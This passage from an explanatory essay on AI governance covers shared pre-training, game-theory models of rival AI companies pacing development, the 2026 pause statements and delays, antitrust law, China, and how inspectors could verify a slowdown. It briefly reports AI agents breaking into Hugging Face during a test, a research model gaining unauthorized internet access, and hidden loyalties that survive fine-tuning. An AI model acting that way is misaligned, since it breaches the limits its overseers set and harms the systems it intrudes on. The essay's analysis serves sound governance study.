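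### One project trains, many companies build

Another design would centralise only part of the work. In *pre-training*, the most expensive stage of building a model, the model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. Developers then *fine-tune* it for particular uses and build products around it.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project to pre-training and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would fine-tune them and compete for customers. It could not sell products, lobby politicians or choose who benefited from its work. Western companies would no longer race to pre-train larger models, and customers could still choose among companies.

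The division is less clear in practice. Developers now get large gains from training models after pre-training, so companies could keep racing at that stage. The project would also need highly capable AI for its own research and safety tests, so its staff would have access to more powerful AI than the project was allowed to sell.

Correlated failure would be a serious problem, because every company's products would inherit the shared model's flaws. A secret loyalty in the shared model might survive every company's fine-tuning, much as the hidden behaviour in Hubinger's experiment survived safety training.

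### Who could stop it, and who could correct it?

These arrangements differ in who could halt dangerous development and in who could find and fix an error:

| Arrangement | Who could stop it? | Who could correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| One American project | The president, or Congress and the courts if they acted in time | Its own staff, and any outsiders it let in |
| Several companies without common rules | Each company could stop only itself | Rivals, outside evaluators and customers |
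| Widely published models | Nobody, once the weights were public | Anyone, but only in their own copy |
| Intelsat-style project | The United States, or other founders if the kill switches worked | Experts from member countries, but few people outside |
| Shared pre-training | Whoever oversaw the shared project | Companies, for flaws they could find and remove by fine-tuning |

A single project is the easiest arrangement to stop if the person in charge wants to stop it, but it may be the hardest if that person is the danger, as in a coup. The Intelsat design improves on this by giving several governments a way to intervene, although they would all depend on the same models and might overlook the same flaw.

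Separate companies have the opposite weakness. One of them might discover that a common training method is dangerous, publish the evidence and stop using it, while its rivals carry on. Fixing the problem would then depend on whether anyone could make the rivals stop too.

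## Can rival developers slow down together?

Separate companies might stop voluntarily if each stood to lose more from a disaster than from slowing down. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they favoured it.

### When restraint pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing as fast as possible). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, which would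 permanently end both companies' profits.

A company's profits grow at a rate *α* when it races and shrink at a rate *β* when its rival does. Suppose *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 30%, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company's capability. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far above the threshold the companies are. Two numbers then decide what happens:

- If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 10% = 5% a year.
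- If one company paces while its rival races anyway, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.5 × 40% = 20% a year.

| Risk of disaster above the threshold | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger |
| 5% to 20% a year | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Pace, because racing forever is a mistake even against a rival that never slows down |

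In the middle range, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If two equally capable companies both slow down, each gets 16% more than if both race. Gan's more pessimistic estimates come from a model in which a developer considers delaying alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can see its rival slow down and respond by slowing down too, and it can threaten to race if the rival cheats.

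Faster safety research helps because it reduces how much a company gains by racing. If the threshold rose three-quarters as fast as a racing company's capability, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2.5% and 10%.

Starting early also helps. Suppose the risk is 10% a year and the companies discount future profits at 20% a year. Two equally capable companies that are already above the threshold will pause for up to 2.3 years while safety catches up. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and still be exposed to the danger.

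I made up the percentages, and nobody knows which range real companies are in. The model also assumes that both companies know the risk, but a company that estimates it at 3% may race even if its rival estimates it at 15%.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Companies use their best models in-house before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and revealing it. A company can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, its lead is too large to close.

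In the example above, with a risk of 10% a year, companies keep pacing only if hidden work is discovered within about 2.4 years. If the risk is 6%, the limit is about five months. Above 20%, companies pace however long discovery takes, and below 5%, they race even if discovery is almost immediate.

The real situation is probably worse, because in the model, an AI system does no harm and earns no profit until it is released. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and companies use unreleased AI systems to speed up their research.

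Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outsiders such as METR track their internal progress, because companies can respond to what they learn about their rivals, which makes cheating less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, but their teams choose their precautions only once. They learn how close the race is but can't punish a rival for cutting corners or reward it for being careful.

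Openness is most useful when companies are already showing some restraint, because evidence that neither has cheated lets both keep holding back. If two companies are racing, learning that they are nearly level may make both speed up. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how good its best model was.

### Trading technology for restraint

Unequally capable rivals might make a different kind of deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing towards an AI that would transform the balance of power. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes.

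When being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is moderate. A leader that is very far ahead expects to win anyway and has no reason to share, while a laggard that is very close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

Paying the laggard to stay out usually fails. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

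Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is not the only reason, since many countries also relied on an ally's weapons for protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew before its first test.

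The model does not measure the gap between the United States and China in months, so it is hard to say whether the gap is the right size for such a deal. American limits on chip exports also work against a deal, because they are meant to widen the gap and the deal depends on keeping it moderate. And if Chinese developers already extract capabilities from American models, as the House chairmen believe, China has less reason to give anything up in return for them.

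### From a petition to a pause

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the total later reached 1,386. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. That common knowledge could matter a great deal if companies are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range,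 where each will pace only if it expects the other to.

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

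Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough to study. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
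3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Rivals responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies.

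OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). It had also paused some frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

During the September pause, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorized behaviour a bigger worry.

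Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects.

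### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

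The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. Its staff can keep improving training methods and existing models, then use what they learn when the run begins.

Lifland expects more from *waiting periods*, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a period of 14 days, and Amodei suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90. Lifland's median estimates assume that developers apply the waiting period throughout the time when AI is taking over AI research:

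| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that limiting what developers do with a new model matters more than limiting when they start training the next one.

The six-week delay still gives Anthropic time to protect the model's weights before anyone can steal them, and it might encourage rivals to slow down too. So far there is little sign that they have. OpenAI's pause ended a month before Anthropic's delay began, and each company acted on its own. Google endorsed pacing in September but kept up its rapid releases that autumn.

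Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company was between training runs anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

### Who should set the pace?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. A limit on the speed of development could help whichever company is ahead when it begins, and smaller companies may struggle to pay for audits. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to bend regulation to their own benefit.

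Both companies have since slowed some of their work, which partly answers him. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with safety laws, and wants American states to be free to pass stricter ones. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Still, Anthropic gives up little by taking these positions until Congress passes a law.

A slowdown can be genuine even if a company benefits from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down only when doing so raises their expected profits.

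The same model supports a different criticism, that companies should not choose the pace themselves, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. In the example above, they would race despite a 4% annual risk of disaster, which most people would consider far too high.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank examiners, since examiners have influence only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

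Amodei concedes much of this in his second essay. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release, and even its training. Lifland expects many disputes about which models are too dangerous, because methods for assessing risk are still immature, but he would rather the government decide than the companies.

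OpenAI also favours common rules. It wrote in September that companies should have to document their safeguards before continuing frontier training that uses reinforcement learning (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). It later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not yet specified where the limits should be.

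### Would it be legal to slow down together?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less or to hold back new products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models would take a similar form, even though its purpose would be to prevent harm.

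Developers that agree to slow down for safety reasons may still be breaking antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court ruled against the society because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

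Congress could get around the problem by passing a law that limits how fast companies develop AI, so that they would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. It could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, and that this would take little time to set up.

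Companies can also slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company watches its rival and responds, which is usually legal. But if executives publicly invited one another to pause and their companies then all paused at once, a court might suspect that they had made a deal.

### Would China join?

Berkowitz saw no sign in September that Chinese companies were having similar second thoughts. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

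By his own figures, that limit is tight. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if American companies used up their whole lead, they would barely gain one year, the low end of what he hoped for.

Amodei would therefore keep the limits on chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If American developers slowed down, China might also slow somewhat, to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models.

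Lifland thinks this is not enough. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so China has to be included. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

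Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. The United States' present lead might be enough if this takes one more year, but not if it takes ten, however well American companies cooperate. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, signed the employees' statement but warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

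### What would inspectors have to check?

Nobody can observe the speed of AI progress directly, so a rule has to limit something else. Each of the main proposals would require different evidence:

| What the rule limits | What inspectors need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for AI research | How many chips a developer has and what they are doing | The same chips can do research or serve customers |
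| Use of a new model in AI research | When the developer finished the model and who has used it since | Small, frequent improvements may not count as a new model |
| Capability, until safeguards are good enough | What the model can do and how well the safeguards work | Tests can miss abilities, and experts disagree about what is safe |

Lifland prefers a limit on computing power to one that depends on judging capabilities and safeguards. One advantage of a computing limit is that chips are easier to count than dangerous abilities are to assess.

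Within the United States, embedded evaluators could collect much of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements that include a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees and a way to settle disputes. Evaluators who talk to staff may hear about a secret training run that the company would leave out of the documents it hands over. To verify a common limit, they would need similar access at every frontier company, including those that have not yet admitted any evaluators.

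Verifying an agreement to slow down between the United States and China would be much harder. Satellites can find large data centres and give some idea of how much power they use, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. Inspectors on site could learn more, but each government would worry that they were spies.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Stafford and Trager find that their technology-sharing deal can work even when neither side can fully monitor the other. A leader that hides its discoveries also gives up some of the profit from using them in products. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, discovering a violation is of little use if it comes too late, and AI that speeds up its own development leaves less time. If a few months of secret research could produce a decisive lead, annual inspections would be too infrequent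 to deter it.

The two governments are still far from such a system. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn about accidents, but it would not let either one check what the other was building.
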